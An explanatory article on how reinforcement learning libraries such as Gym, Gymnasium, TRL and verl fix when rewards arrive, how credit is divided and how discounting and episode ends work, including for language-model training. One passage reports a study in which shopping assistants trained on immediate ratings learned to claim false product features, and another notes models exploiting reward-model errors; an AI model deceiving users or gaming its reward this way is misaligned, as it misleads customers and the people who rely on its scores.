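# How reinforcement learning software interfaces shape assumptions about reward timing

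## How reward timing works, and what a software interface decides

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from scores rather than from correct answers. The program tries something and receives a number, and a training procedure then adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers have used the method on board games, arcade games, robots and the steering of stratospheric balloons, and developers use it to train the language models behind chat assistants. In many of these settings the scores come late. A chess move may decide a game that ends forty moves later, and the program gets its single point only then. Somebody therefore has to decide when to score an action, when to give the program that score and how far back to spread it over earlier actions. Often the people who wrote the software library have already decided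 much of this through the design of its functions and the default values of its options.

### The basic terms

Researchers call the learning program the *agent* and everything it interacts with the *environment*. The agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a *reward*, which is a number. Each such exchange is a *step*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means changing the network's weights. An *episode* is the sequence of steps between one reset and the next, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The *interface* is the set of function calls and return values through which the training program and the environment exchange actions, observations and rewards.

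Training does not usually push for the highest reward at each step. It pushes for the highest *return*, which Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define as the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode, with later rewards scaled down:

return from step t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward received after action t, and γ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 1, every reward counts in full, however distant. Training with γ = 0 is called *myopic* because only the immediate reward counts. For values in between, the weights on a long run of rewards add up to about 1/(1 − γ), so a γ of 0.9 amounts to looking roughly ten steps ahead and a γ of 0.99 roughly a hundred.

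Which behaviour counts as best depends on the discount factor, γ. Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that if researchers run the same algorithm with two discount factors, it is not clear which of the two ideal policies is better. In work on Atari games, a standard test bed, researchers typically train an agent with a γ below 1 but report its undiscounted score, so they evaluate it on a different time scale from the one it learned on. Castro wants papers to state the values of γ used for both training and evaluation.

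The return measures how well things went after an action, but not whether the action affected the outcome. Marvin Minsky raised this difficulty in 1961, and researchers call it the *credit assignment* problem: how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions that came before it. Pignatelli and colleagues give a simple example in which an agent makes a series of two-way choices and gets a reward of 1 if it ends on a particular square. Only the first choice determines whether it will, yet the reward comes at the end, right after a choice that did not matter. In most real problems, feedback is similarly late, noisy and uninformative about its causes.

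### Four questions about time, and one about the judge

Suppose an assistant program is handling someone's correspondence. Action 1 looks up a free slot in the calendar. Action 2 sends an email proposing a meeting. Actions 3 to 6 are unrelated chores, and after action 6 a friendly reply arrives accepting the proposal. The user values a good reply at 1. The question "When does the email get its reward?" combines four separate questions.

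The *evidence window* is how much of the aftermath the judge has seen. A judge can rate the email as soon as the assistant sends it, or wait for the reply. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied only this window while training shopping assistants, with a second language model standing in for the customer. The simulated customer rated the conversation either as soon as it ended or after learning something about how the purchase had turned out. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below that of buying nothing. The assistant had learned, for instance, to claim that a television had a resolution it lacked. When the customer learned about the outcome before rating, satisfaction and real value rose together. The training algorithm was the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the customer knew when rating.

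*Delivery time* is the step at which the score reaches the training program. It may differ from the time of judgement. A judge might rate the email on sight, but the software might send all the ratings together when the episode ends. Delivery time matters because the bookkeeping normally assigns a reward to the step at which it arrives. Unless someone intervenes, a reply that arrives after action 6 becomes the reward for action 6.

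The *optimization horizon* is how many later steps' rewards count when training reinforces an action. The discount factor usually sets it, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a hard cut-off that ignores rewards beyond a certain number of steps. Their main proposal shortens the horizon to a single step, the same as γ = 0, and relies for foresight on an overseer, who gives each action an *approval*, a score for how useful the action looks regardless of what happens later. They also note that an agent trained this way may still behave in ways that work over many steps, much as a language model trained to predict one word at a time can produce a coherent paragraph.

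A short horizon does not guarantee a narrow evidence window, though the two often go together. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approvals by how much each depends on actual outcomes. In the most cautious version, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the job personally. In a looser version, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent, without looking at what the agent does next. Looser still, the overseer could consult a prediction market or play out the rest of the episode in a simulator. In the loosest version, the overseer lets the whole episode run in the real environment and then makes the same calculation as ordinary reinforcement learning, so the two methods are the same even though the horizon is still nominally one step.

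*Update time* is when the weights change in response to a score. Gym, a toolkit that OpenAI released in 2016, returns a reward with every call to its step function. The agent doesn't have to learn at every step, though the interface might suggest that it does. In *OpenAI Gym*, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) deliberately left the agent's side open so that users could write either an "online learning" agent, which updates after each step, or a "batch update" agent, whose algorithm collects the rewards separately and computes a change later. With batch updates, a reward that arrives immediately can stay in memory until long after the episode ends, and one fixed set of weights can produce all six of the assistant's actions.

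Writers use the word "online" to mean different things. Brockman and colleagues mean weight updates at every step. Liang and colleagues use it for a training method in which the model keeps generating fresh responses for scoring during training. Others use it for systems that learn from their users after release. An argument that "online feedback" is dangerous or necessary may therefore hold for one of these meanings but not the others.

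Who computes the score also varies. In Gym, the environment's own code does. In the shopping experiment, a language model playing a customer did. In one of the tasks that Farquhar and colleagues built, the agent first writes test cases and then a program that those tests help to grade, so it partly determines its own score. The choice of judge limits when the score can be given. A game emulator can easily produce a score at every step, but a person cannot rate thousands of actions a minute, and the recipient of an email may not know until next week whether the meeting was worth having.

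All of these quantities measure time in steps, and the software determines how long a step lasts. In the Atari games that Castro examines, the software usually repeats each chosen action for four frames, so 200 million frames make 50 million steps. Earlier work repeated each action for five frames. A ten-step horizon therefore covers 40 frames in one setup and 50 in the other, even though γ is the same.

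Libraries also differ in when an episode ends. Some games give the player several lives, and a library can treat the loss of one life as the end of the episode. Castro found that this option is off by default in Gymnasium and Dopamine, two popular libraries, and on by default in CleanRL and StableBaselines3. When it is on, rewards from later lives don't count towards actions taken in the current one. Switching libraries can therefore shorten the agent's horizon even if the discount factor stays the same. The option had a large effect on scores in Castro's tests.

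### The email in numbers

Here, an action's credit is the return from that action onwards, which simple training methods use to decide how strongly to reinforce the action. The good reply earns a reward of 1, and there are no other rewards. The table shows the credit for three of the six actions under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Has the judge seen the reply? | Action 1 (calendar) | Action 2 (email) | Action 6 (unrelated chore) |
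|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, score arrives after action 6 | Yes | 0.59 | 0.66 | 1 |
| γ = 0, score arrives after action 6 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| γ = 1, one score for the whole episode | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| γ = 0, score written back to action 2 | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| γ = 0, overseer approves on sight | No | its own approval | 0.7 | its own approval |

With γ = 0.9, the email gets 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, because the reward comes four steps later. The chore at step 6 gets more, although it did nothing to bring about the reply. Training corrects this misplaced credit by comparing many episodes. Suppose half the assistant's emails are good and draw a reply, and half are poor and draw none. Good emails then earn 0.66, poor ones earn 0, and the average is 0.33, so a method that measures credit against the average pushes towards good emails and away from poor ones. The chore at step 6 earns the same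 on average however the assistant does it, so the pushes cancel out, though the noise means this may take a great many episodes. The whole-episode score works in the same way, except that the gap between good and poor emails is bigger and recent actions get no more credit than early ones.

When γ is 0 and the score arrives after action 6, the email gets no credit whether it was good or poor, and running more episodes doesn't change that. Someone who looked only at this case could reasonably conclude that myopic training cannot teach a skill whose results come late.

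That conclusion no longer holds if the software writes the score back to the action that earned it. The software keeps the record of action 2 open until the reply arrives, then enters the 1 there, with γ still at 0. The email gets full credit and the chores get none. (With γ = 0.9, the calendar lookup would also get 0.9, which seems about right.) But someone has to know which action the outcome belongs to. This is simple for email, because replies come in threads, but for most outcomes the programmer has to solve the credit assignment problem by hand.

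The overseer approves the email at 0.7 without seeing the reply, so the score is available at once and stays at 0.7 even if the recipient replies angrily. If seven in ten emails like this one get a good reply, the written-back score would also average 0.7 over many attempts, and approval reinforces the email equally with less noise. The two methods differ when the overseer misjudges an email. Written-back scores reinforce any email that gets a good reply, even if it relies on a trick the user would hate, while approval reinforces any email that looks good to the overseer, even if recipients ignore it. If the overseer instead waits for the reply and then gives the email an approval of 0.66, the credit is the same as under γ = 0.9, even though γ is still set to 0.

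### How an interface could mislead

An interface can influence these choices to different degrees. It can make a timing impossible. For example, if the training program discards the record of each action as soon as the step ends, a later reply can't be used to reward action 2. It can also make a timing awkward, so that only determined programmers write the extra layer of code it requires. Or it can allow a timing without any indication that the option exists.

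Missing documentation has caused real errors. An episode can stop because the task is finished or because time ran out, and a learning algorithm should treat these differently, since an episode that ran out of time would have produced more reward if it had continued. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, written by the maintainers of Gym's successor, most users did not know this because nobody had documented it. In July 2022 the maintainers checked the top four search results for tutorials on one standard algorithm and found that only one handled the difference correctly. This is a small sample, and it is evidence of faulty code rather than of bad reasoning about AI.

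Software conventions may also have influenced arguments about myopic training, online feedback and human oversight, and the effect probably depends on how the software restricts reward timing. If it forbids a timing, researchers who try to use that timing discover the restriction. If it makes a timing awkward to implement, people run fewer experiments on it, and later writers find little to cite. A timing that the software allows but doesn't suggest seems most likely to mislead, because a writer can mistake the default for a fact about reinforcement learning.

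*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that unexamined habits have shaped the field. One is to model environments in great detail without having a standard model of an agent. Another is to treat learning as a search that stops once the agent has found a solution. Gym fits the first habit because it specifies environments carefully and does not specify agents. But the mathematics behind the habit dates from the 1950s, so the software may have inherited the assumption rather than created it. The same could be true of assumptions about timing.

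Nobody appears to have measured whether software interfaces affect arguments that involve reward timing, so the evidence is indirect. Software can be blamed for an argument's conclusion only if the argument relies on a particular timing, that timing is a software convention that the theory does not require, and the conclusion changes when the timing does.

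## What the code of Gym and Gymnasium fixes about reward

Gym is the obvious place to look for such conventions because so much other software adopted its interface. In *PettingZoo*, which introduced a library for multi-agent tasks, Terry, Black and colleagues (2020) give a 2021 GitHub count of 669 installable Python packages that depended on Gym, which they call a rough measure. Gym's maintainers have since continued the project as Gymnasium, and Farama Foundation's *gymnasium 1.3.0* (2026) came out in April 2026. That month, SrcLog's *Gymnasium* page showed 11,700 GitHub stars, though a star is only a bookmark. *SHARPIE* (2025) lists thirteen popular reinforcement learning packages, including Gymnasium, and classes them all as using the Gymnasium interface, seven with minor alterations. This slightly overstates the interface's adoption, because the list includes OpenSpiel, which Terry and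 colleagues show has its own interface, where a program gets the rewards through a separate call.

### Reading reset and step

A training program mostly needs two calls:

```
observation, info = env.reset()
observation, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
```

The `reset` method starts an episode and returns the first observation and `info`, a dictionary of diagnostic information, but no reward. The `step` method carries out one action and returns the next observation, the reward, two true-or-false flags about whether the episode has ended, and another `info`.

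The reward is a single number. According to Farama Foundation's reference page *Env*, it can be anything that Python can convert to a decimal number, so it can't be left blank. An environment that has no score yet will therefore normally return 0. In the email example, the assistant's first five actions all get 0, and a training program can't tell whether the judge thought them worthless or hadn't judged them.

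The environment returns a reward every time the training program calls `step`. The program passes in only an action, so it can't request a reward, decline one or pay for a better one. This suits an arcade game, where the score takes little computation. If a person provides the reward, either `step` has to wait for their answer, or the programmer has to return a placeholder and collect the real rating separately.

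The reward also comes in the same call as the next observation. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the rule as r = R(s, a, s′): the reward depends on the state before the action, the action, and the state after it. Here s′ is the environment's whole internal state, most of which the agent may never observe. A programmer can store anything there, including the fact that the assistant sent an email four steps ago, so the reward can depend on any amount of history even though the formula covers a single step. The rule does, however, assign the reward to the step in progress.

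Finally, the interface has no function for changing a reward once `step` has returned it, and the return values include no step number that a later correction could refer to. The interface also can't deliver a reward after an episode ends, because the program must call `reset` before it can call `step` again, and `reset` returns no reward. If the reply to the email comes the morning after the assistant has finished, the programmer has to keep the episode open overnight or send the reward of 1 by another route.

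### "After" and "as a result of"

In the sample code in Brockman et al. (2016), the first action is `a0` and the reward returned after it is `rew0`. Textbooks often number rewards differently. A diagram in *RL-Glue* (Tanner and White, 2009), adapted from Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, gives the reward the same number as the observation it arrives with, so the reward for action t is r_{t+1}. Both conventions describe the same reward at the same moment, but the first numbers it by the preceding action and the second by its time of arrival.

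The documentation changed in the same direction as the sample code. An older page, Gym's *API*, describes the reward as the amount "returned after previous action". By version 0.26, Gym's documentation used the phrase "as a result of taking the action", and Gymnasium keeps that wording. The older phrase specifies only when the reward arrives, while the newer one states that the action caused it. This is false in the email example, where the 1 that arrives after action 6 is not a result of action 6. A reader who took the newer phrase literally would conclude that each reward evaluates the latest action. However, this is only one phrase on a reference page, and there is no sign that anyone has based an argument on it.

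It would be harder to conclude from Gym that reinforcement learning is short-sighted. The older page explains that the agent learns to maximize the reward it accumulates over many steps, and Brockman and colleagues give the goal as the expected total reward per episode. The same documents describe both immediate reward delivery and a long horizon.

Gym's code doesn't set the horizon because it doesn't define an agent. The `agent` object in the 2016 paper's example is only for demonstration. The training program sets the discount factor, the rule for dividing credit and the update time, so the same environment can train one agent with γ = 0 and another with γ = 1 without any change to its code. Of the values that `step` returns, only the `terminated` and `truncated` flags bear on the horizon.

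### Why one flag became two

Until version 0.26, `step` returned a single flag, `done`. To see what was wrong with it, start from the return. The return from any step is the reward at that step plus γ times the return from the next step. Many algorithms exploit this. They keep an estimate V of the return from each state, and instead of waiting for the episode to play out they correct the estimate for the current state towards

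target = r + γ·V(next state)

Researchers call this *bootstrapping*, since the algorithm uses one of its own estimates to improve another.

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the estimated value of the next state is 50, about the discounted value of 69 more steps at 1 point each. If the episode ended because the robot fell over or reached its goal, no more rewards can follow and the target is 1. If it stopped only because a time limit ran out, the next state is still worth an estimated 50 and the target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5.

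Under the old interface, `done` was true in both cases, so a program that relied on it used a target of 1 for both. The agent normally cannot see the clock, so a well-balanced robot at the time limit looks the same to it as one in mid-episode, where the target is 50.5. If one in ten visits to that situation falls on the time limit, the average target drops to 45.55 and the algorithm undervalues the situation. The error then spreads to earlier states, whose targets are computed from this estimate. Only experiments can show how much this affects performance.

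The two flags can also lead to different behaviour. Towers and colleagues imagine a car racing for a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the car may cross the line in a way that would make it crash a second later, because nothing after the line counts. If the finish is a truncation, the car is trained to drive as though the race continued, which makes it somewhat slower. Truncation therefore makes the algorithm optimize for rewards after the end of the episode, which it estimates but the agent never collects. When the deadline is a real part of the task, the Farama Foundation treats it as a termination and advises programmers to include the remaining time in the observation.

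Gym already reported whether a time limit had cut an episode off, under the key `TimeLimit.truncated` in the `info` dictionary. Most users never looked there, so the maintainers rejected gentler fixes, such as a special version of `done` that carried this information, because old programs would have kept running and ignored it. Returning five values instead of four makes an old program stop with an error. The change does nothing for people who stay on the old package, and there were many of them. An undated snapshot in code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage* index shows 723,477 downloads of Gym in a month, against 948,165 for Gymnasium.

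### The interfaces before and beside Gym

Environments handed out rewards along with observations before Gym existed. RL-Glue, which Tanner and White published in 2009, splits an experiment into four programs. The environment program generates observations and rewards. The agent program chooses actions and contains the learning algorithm. An experiment program starts the runs and measures performance, and the glue program passes messages between the others. mloss's *Project details for RL Glue and Codecs* traces the design to a 1996 project by Richard Sutton and Juan Carlos Santamaria. Gym kept the environment interface and dropped the agent interface. Researchers following the textbook were already writing software that assumed reward comes from outside the agent, at every step, twenty years before Gym.

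DeepMind's interface, dm_env, differs in that the environment returns a discount as well as a reward, according to Google DeepMind's *DeepMind RL Environment API*. TF-Agents, a Google library, uses the same kind of record, with four entries: the type of step (first, middle or last), the reward, the discount and the observation. TensorFlow's tutorial *Environments* prints a run of CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. The discount is 1 at every step until the last, when it becomes 0.

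The training program can multiply this discount, d, by its own γ:

target = r + γ·d·V(next state)

With the numbers used above, d = 1 gives 50.5, d = 0.5 gives 25.75, and d = 0 gives 1. The environment can therefore mark a time limit by ending the episode with d still at 1. An environment that returned d = 0 at every step would make training myopic whatever the value of γ, without ending any episodes. In Gym, the same effect would require the environment to signal that the task was over after every action, and the program to reset it each time.

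The Farama Foundation considered this design for Gym and rejected it, partly because, again, old code would have kept running without being fixed. The maintainers also hold that Gym should describe environments without prescribing how to solve them, and they regard the discount as part of the solution. They therefore disagree with DeepMind about whether the horizon belongs to the task or to the learner. Gym doesn't fully follow this principle, since a `terminated` flag already has the same effect as an environment-supplied discount of 0.

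### Automatic resets

Researchers usually run many copies of an environment at once for speed, and a single call to `step` advances all of them. The copies finish their episodes at different times. Waiting for the slowest would waste computing time, so the software resets each copy as soon as its episode ends. This makes it easy to attach a reward to the wrong step at the boundary between episodes.

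In Gymnasium's default *next-step* mode, if one copy of the environment finishes its episode on call 7, that call returns the final reward and observation as usual. On call 8, the software ignores the action for that copy, resets it and returns the first observation of a new episode. The list of rewards for call 8 must still contain a number for this copy, although no action earned it. The training program must discard that entry, as the sample code in *Deep Dive* (Towers, 2025) does, or it will treat the start of the new episode as the result of an action the software never carried out.

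In *same-step* mode, the reset happens inside call 7, so the call returns the old episode's last reward with the new episode's first observation. The old episode's final observation is in `info`. A program that bootstraps from the returned observation after a time limit therefore uses the wrong state. If the new episode's first state has a value of 80, the target is 80.2 instead of 50.5.

A third mode leaves resetting to the programmer. Because the modes take different numbers of calls per episode, Towers warns that software cannot convert one into another, and each training program has to suit a particular mode. Gymnasium used same-step mode before version 1.0, so an upgrade can change which entries are valid. The choice between modes has little to do with credit. *The Value of Autoresetting* explains that developers of fast libraries prefer next-step mode because it hides the time slow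 resets take.

Gym before version 0.22 did not return the final observation under automatic resets, and the documentation of PyTorch's reinforcement learning library describes it as lost. Without that observation, a program cannot compute the 50.5.

### How much Gym rules out

Gym is arguably less strict than all this suggests. Late rewards are ordinary in this kind of interface. The TF-Agents tutorial builds a card game in which the agent tries to get close to 21. In the printed run, the agent draws three cards, gets a reward of 0 each time, stops on a total of 4 and only then receives −17. Gym also has *wrappers*, layers of code between the environment and the training program that can change whatever passes through, including rewards. Its documentation mentions wrappers that alter the reward using data from `info`, which can hold anything.

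The objection is mostly right, except that a wrapper can only process steps as they happen. It can hold back a reward or add to one, but it can't change the training program's stored records to credit action 2 with a reply that came after action 6. Crediting the earlier action requires the wrapper to put a message in `info` and the training program to have code that reads the message and updates its records.

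| Reward timing | Status in Gym and Gymnasium | What a programmer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros, then one score on the last step | Allowed and common | Nothing special |
| γ = 0, or weight updates long after the episode | Not suggested | Set it in the training program |
| Telling a time limit from a real ending | Not suggested before version 0.26, explicit since | Formerly, look in `info` |
| Marking an action as "not yet scored" | Awkward | Agree on a code in `info` |
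| Crediting a late outcome to an earlier action | Awkward | Add step numbers and amend the stored records |
| Asking for a score only when it is worth the cost | Awkward | Add a "request" action, or a route outside `step` |
| A discount that the environment varies from step to step | Awkward | Pass it in `info` and change the learning rule |
| A reward from `step` after the episode has ended | Forbidden | Keep the episode open, or bypass `step` |
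| Bootstrapping at a time limit with automatic resets, before version 0.22 | Forbidden | Upgrade, or do without automatic resets |

The table has only two forbidden entries, and neither would stop a determined researcher. How hard the awkward timings in the middle of the table are to handle depends on who writes the training program. Someone who writes it from scratch can add step numbers and late corrections in an afternoon, since Gym leaves that side open. A ready-made library algorithm reads the reward slot and ignores messages it has no code for, so for someone who uses one, an awkward timing is close to a forbidden one. The history of `TimeLimit.truncated` suggests that information in `info` tends to go unused even when it takes one line to read, since most people trained without it.

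## What the code of language-model training libraries fixes about reward

Gym requires an environment that responds to every action. When a language model answers a question, it writes a text and a judge scores it, with no such environment involved. To train the model by reinforcement learning, programmers must therefore decide what counts as a step.

### Tokens or whole answers

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Programmers can treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state, so a 200-token email takes 200 steps. They can also treat the whole email as a single action, which makes the episode one step long. Researchers call the one-step version a *bandit* problem, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine.

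PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm for training on human preferences, uses tokens. *Back to Basics* (2024) describes the usual setup: each token is an action, γ is 1, and only the token that ends the answer earns a score for quality. That score, R, comes from a *reward model*, a second network that developers have trained to predict which answers people prefer. PPO needs a reward at every step and the reward model produces one number per answer, so, as *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) notes, open-source implementations put R on the last token. Every token also carries a penalty for drifting from a *reference model*, often a copy of the model from before this stage of training:

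r_t = −β·[log π(y_t) − log π_ref(y_t)], plus R if t is the last token

Here π(y_t) is the probability that the model being trained gives to token t after the text so far, π_ref(y_t) is the reference model's probability for it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a β of 0.05 in most runs. With that β, if the model being trained gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the penalty is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. If the token has become less likely than under the reference model, the penalty becomes a small bonus. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without this term, the model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

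The sample code in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has a comment saying γ is typically 1.0 for this kind of training. The reason is that even slight discounting would leave early tokens with little of the final score. With γ at 0.99, the first token of a 200-token email would get 0.99¹⁹⁹, or about 0.14, of that score, and the first token of an 8,000-token chain of reasoning would get practically nothing.

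Whether this training is myopic depends on what counts as a step. If the whole answer is one action, there are no later rewards and γ makes no difference, which fits the definition of myopic training. If each token is a step, the same training has a horizon of hundreds or thousands of steps with no discounting. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) points out that the two views are equivalent at γ = 1. The log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the answer, so the total reward is the same.

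Whether the code treats each token as a step or the whole answer as a single action is a bookkeeping choice. Either way, the horizon ends at the last token, and what the reader does with the answer afterwards counts only if the reward R reflects it. So a discount factor γ of 1 is not evidence that developers train chat models to pursue distant consequences, and giving one reward for the whole answer is not evidence that training ignores planning within it.

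*DPO Meets PPO* criticizes this bookkeeping, calling rewards for individual tokens a natural solution that the bandit formulation cannot accommodate. This is a fairly direct report of a convention hindering a different reward timing. But the criticism concerns a mathematical formulation rather than a software interface, and the paper goes on to build the alternative.

### How PPO and GRPO divide one score

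PPO can give tokens different amounts of credit even when the only score comes at the end. It trains another network, the *critic*, to predict the final score from the text so far. Suppose an answer scores 1, and the critic predicts 0.3 until the model has written the key step of a proof and 0.9 after that. Under the default settings in OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide*, ignoring the drift penalty, each token's credit is the final score minus the prediction made just before it. Tokens up to and including the key step get 0.7 each, and later tokens get 0.1 each.

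The critic takes a lot of memory, and many developers now use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which does without one. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, their mean and population standard deviation are both 0.5, so their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The code in TRL and verl, two widely used libraries, divides by the sample standard deviation instead, which gives about ±0.87. GRPO copies each advantage to every token of its answer, so training makes all the tokens in the first and last answers more likely and all the tokens in the middle two less likely. RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* contrasts GRPO's single advantage for the whole sequence with PPO's separate advantage for each token.

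If a correct answer contains a 300-token false start, those tokens get +1 too. As with the unrelated chore in the email example, training corrects this only over many attempts, and only if false starts are more common in wrong answers than in right ones. If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

The formula requires finished answers, because each score belongs to a complete answer. It also requires several attempts from the same starting point, and all their scores must be available before the update because the mean depends on every one.

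These conditions are easy to meet for a maths problem, which a model can attempt eight times and a program can check immediately. They are hard to meet for the email assistant, because it would have to send four versions of one proposal to the same person, whose reaction to the fourth would depend on having read the other three. If one reply came the next morning, the other three scores would have to wait for it. A simulated recipient would solve both problems, but the assistant would then be trained on the simulation instead of on real replies.

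The algorithm determines whether training needs a group of answers per prompt, and the libraries offer a choice of algorithms. OpenRLHF requires more than one answer per prompt for GRPO but not for PPO. In verl's source code, GRPO accepts a group of one and uses the raw score as the advantage, so a score of 1 reinforces the answer and a score of 0 has no effect.

OpenRLHF lets users subtract the drift penalty from the reward or add it to the *loss*, the quantity that training minimizes directly. When the penalty is part of the reward, with PPO and γ = 1, penalties on later tokens also count against earlier ones, so training discourages a phrase that causes drift fifty tokens later. When it is part of the loss, each token's penalty affects only that token's probability. Moving the penalty from the reward to the loss therefore cuts its horizon to one token, although γ stays at 1. TRL's GRPO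 trainer leaves the penalty out by default.

### One pass through the training loop

TRL is a library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey published in March, breaks one step of TRL's standard GRPO trainer into seven phases:

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts from a dataset.
2. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt.
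3. The reward functions score every answer.
4. The trainer turns the scores into advantages.
5. It computes how the weights should change.
6. It changes them.
7. It sends the new weights to the program that generates text.

Each phase starts only after the previous one finishes. Scoring is the third phase and the weight update is the sixth, so the whole batch is generated with the same weights, and no answer can benefit from the score of another in the same batch. Training cannot continue while any score is missing. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation describes support for "asynchronous" reward functions, which can query a remote service. Several of these functions can wait for responses at the same time, but the trainer still waits for all of them to finish.

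Writing the answers is usually the slow phase. Hugging Face estimates that a batch of 512 answers on a single H100 graphics processor takes about 3 minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters writing 2,000 tokens per answer, and about 3.7 hours for a model with 32 billion parameters writing 32,000. The processors reserved for training sit idle while the model writes.

### Training on answers from older weights

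Asynchronous libraries avoid this idle time by generating and training at the same time, on separate processors. Finished answers wait in a *buffer* until the trainer is ready for them. Hugging Face surveyed 16 open-source asynchronous training libraries and compared, among other things, how many batches the buffer can hold.

TRL's standard trainer has no buffer. Four of the surveyed libraries can generate one batch ahead, and nine, including verl, can buffer a limited number of batches. PipelineRL and Atropos don't limit the buffer's size, but both have a separate setting for how outdated an answer may be. TRL has since added an asynchronous GRPO trainer, and Hugging Face's *Async Distillation* mentions that a newer trainer is modeled on it.

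A deeper buffer means that older weights wrote the answers. By the time the trainer uses an answer, the model may no longer be likely to write it, and reinforcing it is less informative. The libraries use three remedies, often in combination:

- They limit the size of the buffer.
- They label each answer with the version of the weights that wrote it, and discard it when it is too old.
- They reweight it by *importance sampling*, which multiplies a token's influence by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. A token that had a probability of 0.2 when the model wrote it and has 0.3 now counts 1.5 times.

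The age limits are short. The default in Prime Intellect's *Async* documentation is two training steps, and the sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Train with Async GRPO* uses one. According to the survey, the open-instruct library defaults to one and uses eight in production.

New weights may be ready while the model is still writing a long answer. Some libraries let it finish first. SkyRL and SLIME interrupt it and have the new weights continue from the partial text. PipelineRL swaps the weights between one token and the next, with a gap of about 1 to 10 milliseconds. An answer of 30,000 tokens may then come from two or more versions of the weights, but GRPO gives every token in it the same advantage. The software can still correct for the change in weights token by token if it recorded each token's probability when the token was generated.

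OpenRLHF's *Async Training & Partial Rollout* offers the same option and advises against asynchronous training for small models, short answers and sparse rewards. The advice about sparse rewards is relevant here because late rewards are often sparse.

Asynchronous training changes when the model is updated, but the judge still scores a finished answer without seeing anything that happens afterward. The trainer still needs that score before it can use the answer. Hugging Face describes the basic unit in every surveyed library as a "(prompt, completion, reward) triple".

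Even so, a library that can train on an answer written several updates ago solves part of the problem of late scores. It could hold the email in the buffer until the reply came. The main obstacle is the age limit. If a training step takes ten minutes, even open-instruct's production limit of eight steps allows only 80 minutes, so the assistant's email would expire before morning. The developers chose such limits to keep training stable and the processors busy. The survey doesn't discuss waiting for real-world outcomes.

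### What a reward function receives and returns

Most users write a reward function and never edit the training loop, so the data the library passes to that function shapes what they can reward. The table compares TRL, verl and OpenRLHF. ByteDance develops verl, which had the most GitHub stars of the 16 surveyed libraries. The survey doesn't cover OpenRLHF.

| | TRL (GRPO) | verl | OpenRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
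| What the function receives | Prompt, finished answer, its tokens, other dataset columns, state of the training run | Name of the data source, answer, reference answer, extra information | Prompt with answer, prompt alone, reference label |
| What it returns | One number per answer, or `None` | One score per answer | One number per answer |
| Scores for parts of an answer | No slot for them | The reward array has a place for every token, but the simplest scorer fills only the last | One reward per turn, in multi-turn mode |
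| A score that isn't ready | The trainer waits | The trainer waits, or uses 0 after an optional time limit | The guide gives no separate route |

The reference answer comes from the dataset, so it was written before the model answered. It can be used to check whether the model got a sum right, but it contains no record of what the model's answer caused. To reward consequences, the function has to determine them separately, for example by running the code that the model wrote or by using a second model to play the customer. All three libraries permit this, and the example in OpenRLHF's guide is a simple check against the label.

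TRL lets a reward function return `None`, which Gym's reward slot does not accept. The value is meant for mixed datasets, where a maths grader has to skip the programming questions, and it doesn't mean "not yet scored". The trainer in Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* adds up the scores from all the reward functions and ignores any `None`. An answer that receives only `None` therefore gets a total of 0, which goes into the group average like any other score. Suppose four versions of the email have gone out, and two have friendly replies while two are still waiting. If the programmer returns `None` for the two still waiting, training would push against them exactly as if they had failed.

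The optional time limit in verl has a similar effect. It is meant to stop a grading program that gets stuck on a strange answer. When the limit passes, the software prints a message, records a score of 0.0 and continues. That is sensible for a grader caught in an endless calculation, but it would be wrong for a judge who needs more time. By default there is no limit and training waits.

The code in verl is more flexible about scoring parts of an answer than its defaults are. Suppose a programmer gives a solution 0.2 at token 10 for a good plan and 0.8 at token 90 for the right result. With the REINFORCE++ algorithm and γ = 1, the code first computes a return of 1 for the tokens up to the plan, 0.8 for those between the plan and the result, and 0 for the rest. With GRPO, it adds the two scores and gives every token the same credit. It gives no warning that it discards the positions, although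 a comment in the code states that the function handles only outcome rewards. Someone who tried step-level scores with GRPO in verl could easily conclude that they make no difference, without realizing that the software had removed their positions before training began.

Users can replace these parts. verl lets them register their own rule for computing advantages, and Ding explains in *Reward Loop* how to write a custom scorer that uses all the outputs of a multi-part attempt, whereas the default scorers use only the last one. The documentation for Prime Intellect's library defines an algorithm partly by a rule that assigns a weight to each token. Users can write this rule to distribute credit across tokens in any pattern, but it applies only once the attempt is finalized.

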